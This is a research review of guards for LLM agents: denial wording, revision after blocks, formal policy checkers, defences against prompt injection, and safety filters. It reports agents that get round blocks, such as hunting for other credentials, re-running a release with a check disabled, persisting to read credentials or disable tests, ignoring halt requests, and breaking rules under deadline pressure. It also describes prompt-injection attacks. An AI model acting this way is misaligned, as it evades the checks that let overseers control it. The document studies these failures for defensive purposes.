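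| Denial with a next step | "The command did not run. Show the user the matching branches and ask which ones to delete." | How to carry out the step |

A denial message is most helpful when it suggests a correct next step, but Codex's guard leaves the agent to find one. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, when the guard denies an action, the agent receives the guard's reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome through a workaround. The agent may continue only with a "materially safer alternative"; otherwise, it must stop and ask the user.

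The option to ask the user is important when the guard blocks a safe action by mistake. Without it, the agent may search for a safer version that doesn't exist, when the user could settle the matter in one reply. Such mistakes can make up most of a guard's blocks, as the earlier base-rate calculation showed.

### Revision after a block

The agent reads a denial after the block has stopped the unsafe call, so a better message can prevent further harm only by changing what the agent does next. If agents rarely follow a blocked call with another unsafe one, a better message can prevent little further harm.

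Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026), in *RAIL Guard*, tested how much revision adds to a block. They wrote 400 scenarios involving payments, health records, email, files and databases, and system administration. They then ran four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on every scenario under four conditions, 6,400 runs in total.

| Condition | Unsafe execution | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 10.6% | 70.2% |
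| Guard checks only the agent's text | 8.1% | 71.0% |
| Guard checks each tool call before it runs | 7.7% | 70.8% |
| Same check, and the agent can revise its plan | 7.1% | 71.3% |

The full system reduced unsafe execution by a third compared with no guard, but most of that reduction came from checking the calls. Revision lowered the rate by another 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.614). For one of the four models, GPT-5.3, unsafe execution was higher with revision (14.0%) than without it (13.2%).

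Revision also had few opportunities to help. Agents attempted only 31 revisions in the 1,600 runs that allowed them. Revision could not prevent unsafe calls that the guard missed, because the agent revises its plan only after a denial. None of the 31 revisions led to a different unsafe call, but with so few attempts the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

The share of tasks completed also hardly changed, both in the text of Verma and colleagues' paper, which puts it at about 71%, and in a chart caption, which puts it at 34% to 38%.

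The same team also tested revision on written answers, where agents had far more to revise. It used 426 answers that had scored below 7 out of 10 on its own scale for responsible AI. On the five qualities that rewriting could realistically fix, retrying brought 79.8% of the answers up to standard without feedback and 86.6% with it. The answers were about equally useful either way.

Feedback alone doesn't explain the much larger gap in the paper's headline comparison, 96.9% against 49.1%, because a separate, safety-tuned model rewrote the answers for the 96.9% result. That model's answers were also less useful, scoring 3.65 out of 5 compared with 4.70 for the originals.

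### Enforcing a written policy

Customer service gives a guard clearer rules to work with than most coding tasks do, because companies write down what their staff may do. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, turned the policies of three simulated businesses, a shop, an airline and a phone company, into code. They used Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their guard, LeanGuard, decides on each call as follows:

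allow = (a permit covers the call) and (every requirement holds) and (no prohibition applies) and (no check ended in an error)

For example, the shop's policy lets an agent exchange items only if the customer has logged in, owns the order and has confirmed that particular exchange. Some rules require steps in a certain order, such as looking up a flight booking before cancelling it. The guard checks these rules against the company's database and a log of earlier events, so an agent cannot satisfy a rule just by writing that the customer has agreed. If a fact is missing, the guard denies the call.

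Sankar and colleagues proved that the program applies the rules exactly as formally defined, but not that the rules themselves are right. A language model drafted the rules from the written policies, people corrected the drafts, and two of the final rules were stricter than the originals.

The team then gave 278 tasks to five Qwen models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters, while another model played the customer. Each agent worked without a guard, with a guard that sent denials without explanation, and with a guard whose denials included the broken rule and a hint, such as asking the customer to confirm the exchange.

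| Result | No guard | Bare denials | Rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Forbidden calls that ran | At least 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Blocked calls | None | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | None | 34 of 620 (5.5%) | 48 of 526 (9.1%) |

No forbidden call ran with either kind of denial, because the guard applies the same rules that define a forbidden call. A language model also compared the agents' actions with the full written policies, including parts that the code did not cover. It flagged 9.7% of episodes without a guard, 5.6% with bare denials and 6.5% with denials that included the rule and a hint. Chance could explain the difference between the two kinds of denial, so the more helpful message did not make the agents measurably safer.

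Including the rule and a hint in denials may have helped agents finish their work. Bare denials lowered the task completion rate by 3.8 points, which is unlikely to be chance. Adding the rule and hint recovered about half of that loss, but the two-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Four of the five models did better with the rule and hint, while the largest did worse. Most of the tasks it newly failed involved no denials, so the message can't have caused those failures.

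Nearly all of the lost work was in the shop, where completion fell by about eight points with either message. Two of the rules were stricter than the written policy, and one of these, which allowed only one modification per order, stopped 158 calls. So some of the loss may come from that rule's strictness, which rewording the denial could not have fixed.

### Why so few denied actions recovered

The rule and hint most clearly reduced repetition. After a bare denial, agents repeated the call and were denied again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when they knew the rule. Total blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. This saves time and money, but the guard would have stopped the repeated calls anyway.

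The recovery rate rose from 5.5% to 9.1%, which was statistically significant but still low. Sankar and colleagues count an action as recovered only if the agent meets the missing requirement and then carries out the same action. An agent that drops a forbidden action and uses the right tool instead does not count. Their breakdown of 1,613 denials, from both kinds of guard, shows how often the original action was worth recovering:

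| What the agent needed to do | Denials |
|---|---|
| Use a tool that it was allowed to use | 534 |
| Take an earlier step first, such as identifying the customer | 298 |
| Change a value in the call | 252 |
| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 |
| Get the customer's approval | 185 |
| Nothing, because the policy did not allow the action | 153 |

In about a fifth of the denials, the agent had no alternative action to take and should have stopped trying. In another third, it had called the wrong tool, usually one that belonged to the customer's own phone. In the remaining cases, fewer than half of the total, a corrected version of the same action could have gone ahead. Software can work out some of these corrections itself, as a later section describes.

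Recovery was associated with finishing the task. About 73% of the actions that agents recovered after receiving a rule and hint belonged to completed tasks, while agents completed only 35% of tasks that had a denial and no recovery. Agents may have been able to recover mainly on easier tasks, so recovery may not explain the whole gap.

### Recovery in deployed agents

OpenAI reports a much higher rate for Codex. Trębacz and colleagues write that in the company's internal use, the agent continues after a denial and finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases. After the seven denials in their snapshot, it found a safer path four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

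This doesn't mean that Codex recovers six times as well as the agents in the LeanGuard tests. OpenAI counts any acceptable solution, including a different action, and it tested its own coding agent on real work, while three of the five Qwen models had four billion parameters or fewer. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it decided that a solution was acceptable. And no comparison group received bare denials, so it's unclear how much of the recovery was due to the explanation, since a capable agent may often guess what was wrong without one.

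Counting only the cases in which the agent continues also undervalues the other three. If a guard has blocked an agent from deleting a colleague's branches, asking the user is probably better than finding another way to clean up. Trębacz and colleagues watch for agents that try to game the reviewer, and they stop a run after repeated denials partly to discourage this.

Feedback can also correct ordinary mistakes. Naik and colleagues built a guard that checks whether an agent has left out a required step, made an irrelevant call or supplied a bad value. In tests with Claude Opus 4.5 on 580 simulated office tasks, the guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and spoiled only two of the 429 tasks that the agent had completed correctly without it. Most of these failures were tool-use errors rather than dangerous actions, so the result is stronger evidence about task completion than about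 safety. The tests also had no comparison group with plain blocks.

Preventing harm does not guarantee that the agent will finish the task another way. *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested an agent on 45 ordinary computer tasks, each with a tempting shortcut that caused damage and a safe alternative. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. The best guard cut unsafe completions to 15, but safe completions stayed at 28.

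### Agents that follow an attacker's instructions

The experiments so far mostly involved honest requests. An agent that has been prompt-injected may keep trying to follow the attacker's instruction after a guard blocks its first attempt. The wording of the denial might matter more in that case, because the agent can learn from it where the instruction came from.

In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a guard that explains its verdicts. Before a tool call runs, the guard writes a short analysis, then judges whether the user's request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack, and how safe the call is. The agent receives the analysis and the judgments and can choose a different action.

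The team compared this with having the same guard end the run as soon as it detected an attack. The table shows results for an agent based on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, on two sets of tests, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench.

| Test | Result | No guard | Guard ends the run | Guard gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Attacks succeeded | 56.2% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo | User's tasks completed | 26.9% | 20.8% | 42.8% |
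| Agent Security Bench, attack in the request | Attacks succeeded | 82.3% | 5.5% | 6.8% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack in the request | User's tasks completed | 12.5% | 2.8% | 18.9% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack in tool output | Attacks succeeded | 80.0% | 5.5% | 6.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack in tool output | User's tasks completed | 48.0% | 46.6% | 49.0% |

Feedback and ending the run both stopped nearly all of the attacks. Feedback let slightly more through, but the agent finished more of the user's tasks. It sometimes finished more than it had without any guard, because the attack no longer distracted it. An agent based on a small Qwen model showed the same pattern. Across the six comparisons, feedback allowed 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points more attacks and raised task completion by 2 to 26 points.

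The version that ended the run also had an extra filter for suspicious input, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of ending the run. The filter may have stopped a few more attacks and a few more legitimate tasks.

A second test varied only the message the Qwen agent received. Attacks hidden in tool output succeeded 86.5% of the time without a guard, 26.0% when the agent received only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it received the full explanation. The guard judged the agent's first unsafe call the same way with either message, so the difference between them must come from what the agent did afterwards. This is the best evidence here that explaining a denial can prevent harm. The agent apparently needed to know that it was following an attacker and not the user, which a rating alone doesn't make clear.

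### Training a guard to ask for revisions

A guard that explains its decisions can still stop a task unnecessarily. Sun and colleagues wanted a guard that would drop the attacker's part of a task and keep the user's. They collected 5,288 agent tasks and recorded how agents carried them out. They labelled the correct verdict "update" if an attack had diverted the agent from a legitimate task, and "refuse" if the user had asked for something harmful.

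GPT-5.4 then wrote feedback for each recording, describing what the user wanted, what the agent planned to do, whether the two matched, and what the risks were. The team discarded feedback with the wrong verdict and trained a smaller Qwen model on the rest.

Running the trained and untrained versions of the small model in the same loop shows what the training added. The figures are averages for four agents on Agent Security Bench, with attacks in the request and in tool output weighted equally.

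| Set-up | Attacks succeeded | User's tasks completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
| Loop with the untrained guard | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Loop with the trained guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

The untrained guard stopped the most attacks, but mainly by making the agent refuse. With the trained guard, the agent completed more than twice as many of the user's tasks, but nearly twice as many attacks succeeded. Five more successful attacks in every hundred might be acceptable in a test with simulated tools, but not for an agent that can make payments.

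The gain in useful work also depends on how easily the attack diverts the agent, because an agent that resists attacks better has less lost work to recover. GPT-5.1 resisted attacks in tool output best of the four. Under those attacks, the trained guard raised its task completion only from 70.4% to 72.8%, while the share of successful attacks fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

The loop alone is not enough to redirect an agent. When Sun and colleagues put ToolSafe's guard into their loop with one Qwen agent, the agent refused in 94.6% of the runs with attacks in tool output and completed 0.6% of the tasks. They also tested ToolSafe in its original form, and agents completed 10% to 16% of tasks under those attacks, far below the 49% and 58% that Mou and colleagues reported.

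The two teams used different agents and attacks, and Sun and colleagues counted a task as complete only if the agent used all the required tools in the right order. Each team's guard did best in that team's own tests, so an outside comparison is useful. Sankar and colleagues ran ToolSafe on their customer-service tasks, which contained no attacks, and it lowered task completion only slightly, from 72.7% to 71.6%. But the share of episodes in which a call forbidden by company policy took effect also fell only slightly, from 2.0% to 1.6%, which could be chance. A guard trained to detect attacks may not detect a refund that breaks the shop's rules.

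### The case against explaining a denial

*KAIJU* (Guerin and Guerin, 2026) argues that a denial should give the model no information. If the agent learns why a guard blocked a call, it can rephrase the command, try another tool or test exactly where the limit lies. The paper cites Nasr and colleagues, who adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and breached them all.

In one system, a model plans a set of tool calls, and a separate program then decides which may run. The program checks that the tool is on an approved list, that its potential impact is within a limit set for the task, and that an outside service permits the action. If a call fails any of these checks, the model receives only a generic failure, the same as it would get from a broken tool, so it cannot tell that a rule blocked the call.

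The argument against detailed denials is strongest when someone is looking for gaps in the rules. A malicious user can use the details to write a request that is more likely to be allowed. Someone who hides instructions in a web page usually cannot see the denial, but the agent following those instructions can. When the agent and the user are both honest, a clear rule mostly helps the agent comply.

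If a rule is complete and a program enforces it exactly, knowing the rule doesn't help an agent bypass it. In the shop, an agent that learns it needs the customer's confirmation still has to get that confirmation before proceeding. A guard that relies on a language model's judgement is easier to bypass, because an agent that knows what the guard objected to might win approval for the same action by describing it differently.

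Hiding the reason for a block also creates a risk that the system will look for a workaround. When a call fails in KAIJU, another part of the system tries different inputs or another tool. That is sensible if a website is down, but after a block the system should stop, and the model hasn't been told that. Codex's denials, by contrast, explicitly forbid workarounds. The next section examines how often agents look for them anyway.

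Guerin and Guerin tested their system's speed and how many queries it completed, but not whether hiding denials makes agents safer. Measurements from other studies mostly suggest the opposite. Agents in the LeanGuard tests repeated blocked calls more often when they did not know the reason, and ToolSafe's agent fell for more attacks when it received only a rating. But neither study tested an agent or user trying to learn the guard's limits, so they do not rule out the danger Guerin and Guerin describe.

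A denial that names a next step, such as "Show the user the matching branches", may be a reasonable compromise because it helps the agent continue and reveals less about the guard than the exact rule would. None of these experiments compared a next step alone with a rule alone. LeanGuard's feedback contained both, so it is unclear which helped.

### What redirection adds to a block

A denial's wording can directly improve safety only by lowering *w*, the share of stopped actions whose harm still occurs, because the wording does not help the guard detect the first unsafe call.

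Whether asking for a safer action improves safety depends on why the agent proposed the unsafe one. With honest requests, revision made no measurable difference to safety in the RAIL Guard or LeanGuard tests. Blocked agents seldom caused the same harm in another way, so the message had little to prevent. Under prompt injection, an agent that continues after a block is much safer if it receives an explanation than if it receives only a rating. It is still slightly less safe than an agent whose run ends at once, but it finishes more of the user's work.

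That useful work could improve safety indirectly if more people leave a guard on when it is less disruptive. With the figures used earlier, where a quarter of sessions run without a guard, 0.44% of all actions end in harm. Halving *w* from 10% to 5% would lower this to about 0.41%. Reducing the share of unguarded sessions from 25% to 20% would lower it to about 0.40%, even if *w* stayed at 10%. None of these studies measured whether better denials lead people to keep their guards on.

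## Whether agents obey warnings and accept denials

A warning works only if the agent heeds it, and even a block can fail if the agent then finds a workaround.

### A search tool that refuses

Search tools normally return their closest matches even when nothing they hold answers the question, and an agent can build a confident wrong answer from irrelevant text. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested what happens if the tool returns a warning or a refusal instead. They removed articles from a searchable copy of Wikipedia so that it no longer held the answers to 557 questions. The right response was then "unknown". Three agents, based on two Qwen models and Claude Haiku 4.5, responded to refusals:

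| What the tool returned | Agent declined to answer |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages | 24.4% |
| The same passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code meaning "no result" | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, an explanation and advice to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning added only 4.8 points. Most of the larger gain came from withholding the passages, since an empty list worked nearly as well as an explained refusal. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of removing the bad material than about the effect of mild or firm wording. Wording did matter for Haiku, which declined 57% of the time after an explanation and 81% when the refusal also included the advice.

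An explained refusal had little effect on two stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, raising their rate from 1.4% to 3.2%. An instruction in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, raised it to 17.3%. After a refusal, the models mostly answered from memory and were right on 39% of the questions, so ignoring the tool was sometimes reasonable. The tool refused because evidence was missing, and these models might respond differently to one that refuses a dangerous action, such as deleting a database.

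### Notices that ask an agent to leave

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) told agents to check the free disk space on a server. The agents had working credentials, but when they connected they saw a notice that prohibited automated access and asked AI agents to disconnect. Nothing enforced the notice, so it was a warning in the sense used here, despite its firm wording.

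In the first experiment, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Code withdrew in all 12 runs with the notice and finished the task without it. Munirathinam then added a claim to the system prompt that the server's owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o, the more capable of the two OpenAI models, went ahead in four of five runs, while the other two agents still withdrew. Both responses seem defensible, because GPT-4o did what a real owner would have wanted, and Claude Code, which gave the server's own notice more weight than the claim, would have been harder to deceive.

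Models obeyed less often in a larger experiment with 20 runs per model. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always withdrew, while GPT-4o withdrew in 75% of runs and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 55%, an average of 82.5% across the four. A fifth model, Llama 3.3, rarely reached the notice. Newer models have replaced most of these, so the spread between models is probably a better guide than any single rate.

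Milder notices had almost no effect. A request to slow down did not measurably change what agents did. Another notice let agents proceed but asked them to acknowledge it, and in 100 runs no agent mentioned it to the user. Developers who want a user to see a warning should therefore have the host program display it rather than rely on the agent to pass it on.

Timing also mattered. Munirathinam told two OpenAI models to halt partway through a server check, and they carried on in all 40 runs. When the message appeared in a command's output, the models never mentioned it in their final reports. When it arrived as a message in the conversation, they always mentioned it, but only after finishing the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs. In a separate test with six models, agents stopped on request in 28 of 120 runs, whereas a host program that ended the loop when it detected the message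 stopped all 120.

### Rules that agents read and break

The agents that finished first and mentioned the halt later had noticed the instruction. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) studied what makes an agent override a rule it knows. Twelve models acted as a purchasing assistant that had to recommend a printer toner supplier. The system prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, and the cheapest one with the environmental certificate charged $5,200.

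Ten of the twelve models always chose a certified supplier when the rule used the word "requires" and mentioned no fine. Other versions of the rule separated the models, as these four examples show:

| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, no fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
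| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

The small fine was $2,400 and an audit was described as unlikely, so breaking the rule was cheaper on average than obeying it. Some models seem to have treated the rule as a price to pay rather than a prohibition once it carried a fine. Economists saw a similar effect at daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres began fining them for it. Across all the wordings and fines, compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5% depending on the model.

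Pressure from people at the company lowered compliance further. When the user mentioned an urgent deadline and the rule had neutral wording and a small fine, no model complied in more than 9% of runs. A manager's blanket permission reduced compliance to zero in 15 of the 48 combinations of model and fine. But with the neutral wording, agents were told only that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k". Some may have read this as background, so these figures do not show that a deadline overrides a clear command.

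The agents seldom hid what they were doing. In 96% of 6,743 violations, they mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning. Many corrected themselves when the user asked them to double-check, which suggests a warning may work better if it makes the agent reconsider a particular choice.

In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) built a warning of that kind. When an agent broke a set procedure, the guard blocked the call and explained the problem, but let the call through if the agent repeated it. Agents rarely repeated a blocked call, and five of seven models followed the procedures better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved most, from 0.60 to 0.87 out of 1. The tasks were artificial arithmetic exercises in which breaking the procedure gained the agent little, so agents may repeat blocked calls more often when a forbidden call is the quickest way to finish.

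Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, compared weaker and stronger ways of using information about which steps in an agent's project were finished, cancelled or not yet allowed. One Qwen model got through 38% of projects without a mistake when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and a direct instruction at each turn (for example, that a step was already done) raised it to 84%. Adding a guard that enforced the instruction raised it to 98%, although much of that last gain disappeared when replies were scored more leniently.

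More capable models obeyed these instructions more often. The smallest of three models followed 85% of the instructions not to carry out a step, and the strongest followed all of them. But in the search experiment, the strongest models were among the least obedient. The results may differ because Zhang and colleagues put the instructions in the user's messages, where they served the user's plan, while the search tool's refusals competed with what the models already knew.

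### Why a denied agent keeps trying

In two incidents from Anthropic's internal log, agents met a barrier and did not stop. One agent began looking for other credentials without asking after its login failed partway through a task. Another tried to release software, failed an automatic check, and tried again with the check turned off.

Training is one likely cause. Trębacz and colleagues write that an agent optimised to complete tasks is under pressure to treat an approval boundary as "just another obstacle to overcome". The search experiment included an extreme case, Search-R1, a model trained with rewards for correct answers but none for "unknown". After a refusal, it declined to answer less than 1% of the time. In 72% of the runs where it then answered wrongly, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned.

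In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how long agents persist at software repairs they cannot complete without outside help, for example because they have no permission to edit the source folder. They tested eight models. In 98.6% of runs the agent collected enough evidence to know it was blocked, on average after seven or eight steps. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and about a third of runs continued to the 80-step limit. The agents could have ended honestly at any time by submitting the work as unverified.

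About 4% of these runs included an unsafe request, such as an attempt to read protected credentials or disable a test. Agents made all of these requests after they had enough evidence to stop. The rate was 18% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and far lower for the other models. Chen and colleagues attribute the requests to training that rewards completion. This explanation fits the pattern, but they did not compare versions of a model with different training.

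Persistence is also often the right response to an error. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 coding agents under restrictions like those in many companies, such as limited network access and read-only folders. The agents learned of a restriction only when something failed. Of 89 tasks, 82 were still possible within the rules, but for 32 of these the standard solution no longer passed and the researchers had to write a permitted alternative. An agent that stopped at the first error would have failed tasks it was allowed to complete. All 12 agents still completed fewer tasks under the restrictions, by 7 to 18 percentage points, and persistence was expensive. Grok 4.5, whose completion rate fell least, cost 167% more to run.

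Agents can also confuse a denial with a fault because both arrive in the same form. In *From Denial to Detour*, Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026) examined three programs that run agents and found that each returns both denials and technical errors to the model as ordinary tool output, with only the wording to distinguish them. All nine models they tested still responded to the wording, and were 9 to 50 percentage points less likely to pursue the same result by other means after a denial than after a fault. The models treated a failure with no stated reason much like a fault, which weakens the earlier argument for hiding the reason for a block. When a denial came with recovery advice written for faults, most of the models became much more likely to complete the denied action, and removing the advice largely reversed this.

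Retrying is a normal response to a formatting error, but a guard can still block the retry. In an airline case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, but the first attempt failed because of a formatting error. The agent tried again without mentioning it. The guard blocked the second attempt because the airline's policy requires a fresh confirmation immediately before each booking, and the customer's approval had covered only the first attempt. The agent accepted the denial and passed the customer to a member of staff, citing the rule.

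Other recent tests also found that agents usually respect a boundary. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave three coding agents small projects with tempting ways to break a rule, such as an old route to a service marked "do not use". In 90 steps behind a guard, agents tried to cross a boundary five times, and the guard stopped every attempt. All five attempts came from OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. They don't give a value for *w*, the workaround rate in the earlier calculation, because they include first attempts as well as attempts after a block. Dhuri also ran each case only once.

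### Safer substitutes and other routes to the same harm

An agent that changes its approach after a denial may be doing exactly what the guard's designers want. What matters is whether the new action would still cause the harm that the block prevented. The branch deletion and Anthropic's two other incidents illustrate the difference:

| Barrier | Safer substitute | Another route to the same harm |
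|---|---|---|
| A guard blocks the deletion of branches on the shared server | Show the user the matching branches and ask which to delete | Remove the same branches by other means |
| A login fails during a task | Ask the user for access | Use credentials meant for a different task |
| A check stops a software release | Fix the problem that the check found | Release the software without the check |

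Whether switching tools counts as a workaround depends on why the first attempt failed, so the agent needs to know the reason. If a file transfer fails because a program has crashed, the agent can usually send the file with another program. But if a guard denied the transfer because the file is confidential, sending it with another program would do the same damage.

Sometimes the agent cannot tell which column an action belongs in. If the guard blocked a safe action by mistake, getting the same result another way would do no harm. But an agent that decides this for itself is overruling the guard, so it should ask the user. In OpenAI's Codex, the user can approve one denied action for a single retry, and the guard reviews it again with the approval in view. The guard may still deny the action if company policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

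### Making a denial clear

The first countermeasure is to distinguish denials from faults. Codex adds a stronger instruction to a denial than to an ordinary sandbox error. If the guard times out, Codex reports this to the agent and adds that a timeout alone does not mean the action is unsafe. Advice about recovering from faults belongs in fault messages. A denial can still include a next step, as the previous section suggested, but someone has to write it specifically for the denial and check that it leads away from the forbidden result.

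The agent also needs to receive the denial promptly. When the guard built by Zhang and colleagues reported a refused step only at the next turn, a small Qwen model's replies called the work complete in 70 of 86 cases. When the guard reported the refusal in the same turn, the replies did so in none of 89 cases.

A second countermeasure is to state in the denial that the outcome is off limits. If the denial names only a command, the agent has to guess whether another command would be acceptable. Codex and Claude Code both forbid workarounds in their denials, but neither company's account compares denials with and without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. The instruction also depends on the agent obeying it, and obedience varied widely between models in the experiments above, so the guard has to keep checking later calls.

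Like Codex, Claude Code limits repeated denials. After three in a row or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and hands the decision to the user. When it runs unattended, it ends the process instead. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, adds that each background agent in Claude Code keeps its own count, so one agent's denials do not count toward another's limit.

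Three denials in a row suggest that the agent is stuck on one action, while the session total catches denials spread over a long task. The guard's mistakes can also add to the total. At the 0.4% false positive rate that Anthropic reported in March, an agent would get an average of 20 mistaken denials in 5,000 safe calls. Codex avoids this build-up by counting only the denials in its last 50 reviews.

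Ending a run can lose work that the agent could have corrected. Elkoussy and Perez also tested a stricter guard that ended the run after three violations of the same rule. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.53 with this guard and 0.60 with no guard. In the paper's table, three of the seven models scored lowest with the stricter guard out of the three settings, although the count in its text is four. Letting the user decide avoids some of this loss.

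## Automatic correction and approved ways to stop

After a denial, the agent has to find a safer action or recognise that it should stop, and some agents do neither. Developers can have the system supply a safer action so the agent doesn't have to find one. They can also give the agent an approved way to report a problem and end the task.

### Acting before harm becomes unavoidable

Control engineers, who design systems such as autopilots, use safety filters. A safety filter lets the main controller act until it proposes an action that would make harm unavoidable, then replaces that action with one that still allows harm to be avoided. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, built safety filters for language-model agents. They argue that blocking an action is sometimes dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle and the guard only blocks its next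 command, the car hits the obstacle.

The filter needs a measure of how far the world is from failure, written *ℓ*(*s*) for a state *s*. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the budget minus the total in the cart. A negative number means that failure has already happened. The guard sees only a text description of the world, so it works with an estimate of the situation, *z*. The value of that situation is

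*V*(*z*) = max over all policies of [min over all future times *t* of *ℓ*(*s*ₜ)]

In words, suppose that from now on the agent does everything it can to avoid failure, and find the closest it would still come. If *V* is negative, failure is unavoidable. To judge an action *a*, the filter looks one step ahead:

*Q*(*z*, *a*) = min{*ℓ*(next state), expected *V* of the next situation}

If *Q*(*z*, *a*) is above zero, the action runs. Otherwise the filter runs the action with the highest *Q* in its place.

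An invented shopping example shows why the filter has to look ahead. A cart holds $80 of goods, the budget is $50, and the agent can remove only two items before checkout. One item costs $20, another costs $15, and the rest cost $5 each. Only the total at checkout counts. Removing a $5 item first lowers the total, but the agent can then get it down only to $55, a margin of −5. If it removes the $20 item first, it can still reach $45, a margin of +5. The filter would therefore have the agent remove the $20 item instead of the $5 one.

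A positive score isn't a guarantee. *Q* averages over what might happen next, and in practice the guard has to learn it from experience.

### Driving and shopping tests

Pandya and colleagues trained a small Llama model as a guard called ReGuard. They trained it in simulators, based on outcomes such as a crash or an overspent budget rather than on how safe an action sounded.

The driving test involved steering a simulated car past obstacles using a written description of the road. The researchers first had each guard do all the steering itself:

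| Guard | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter with exact knowledge of the car's position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Guard trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning and no special training | 39.5% | 59.4% |

They then had ReGuard monitor three other language models and take over only when it predicted trouble. They compared it with a flag-and-block guard, a version of the safety classifier LlamaGuard that they had retrained for driving. The blocking guard had the fewest crashes, but only because it ended the simulation when it detected danger. With it, the cars reached the goal no more often than without a guard. All three models had their highest success rates with ReGuard.

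Giving the blocking guard a skilled driver to take over did not help much either, because the guard had learned to recognise only whether the next action would cause a crash. By then it was often too late to steer away. A guard that supplies corrections therefore has to detect danger earlier than one that only blocks. ReGuard had a milder form of the same problem, having flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery driving later failed.

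The shopping test is much weaker evidence. It used eight starting carts, a $50 budget and a limit of five removals. ReGuard kept seven carts within the budget, as did GPT-4o with no special training. The untrained model that ReGuard was built from kept five within the budget.

In a third test, the guard could only advise a simulated driver, played by another language model. Safe arrivals rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% for a driver who listened only to urgent advice. The researchers had told the guard which way to steer, so this tested how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find the safe action.

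The method needs a simulator that predicts outcomes reliably and a fixed definition of failure. Both are available for a car. They are much harder to supply for an agent that deletes branches on a shared server, because the harm depends on whether a colleague still needs the work. Doing nothing is also usually safe there, so simply blocking the action has less of a downside than it would in a car. A safety filter is most useful where delay can hurt someone, as it could have in the hospital trial.

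### Editing a blocked call

Sankar and colleagues tested a simpler kind of correction for LeanGuard, their guard for customer-service agents. It looks for a small change that would make a blocked call acceptable, without predicting the future.

Suppose that an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60. The agent proposes to spend 70 more, which would bring the total to 130. The most it can still spend is 100 − 60 = 40, so the system can cut the payment to 40, if the task allows a smaller amount. In general, the system searches for new arguments *x*′ that meet two conditions:

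(changing the call to *x*′ preserves the user's intent) and (the policy allows the call with *x*′)

The program tries up to 32 candidate changes in order of preference and returns the first one it can prove the policy allows. The search does not use a language model and took a median of 2 milliseconds.

The team ran the program on the denials from its customer-service tests. Such an edit can fix only the 252 denials that were due to a value in the call. The program found a provably acceptable change for 88 of those (35%), or about 5% of all the denials. In 64 cases, the change sent a refund to the original payment method. In another 18, it paid for a flight change by card instead of with a travel certificate.

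Success depended heavily on the rule. The program repaired 64 of 65 denied returns, but only 4 of 58 bill payment requests and none of 38 flight bookings. For 47 of the 252 denials, it had no candidate changes to try.

The search took place after the conversations had ended, so no agent received a correction, and the effect of corrections on task completion is unknown. In 22 of the 88 cases, the agent later made the same change by itself. Of those 22 tasks, 16 succeeded, compared with seven of the other 66. The corrections often seem to have been what the task needed, although the agents that found them may have been doing better in general.

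### Where automatic correction fails

LeanGuard proves that the policy allows the new call, but not that the user wants it. Cutting a payment from 70 units to 40 may be fine for topping up an advertising account, but a payment of 40 won't settle an invoice for 70. A customer who learns that a refund can go only to the original card might prefer to keep the item. Someone has to specify in advance which changes preserve the user's intent, and for a vague request such as "clean up old branches" that may be impossible.

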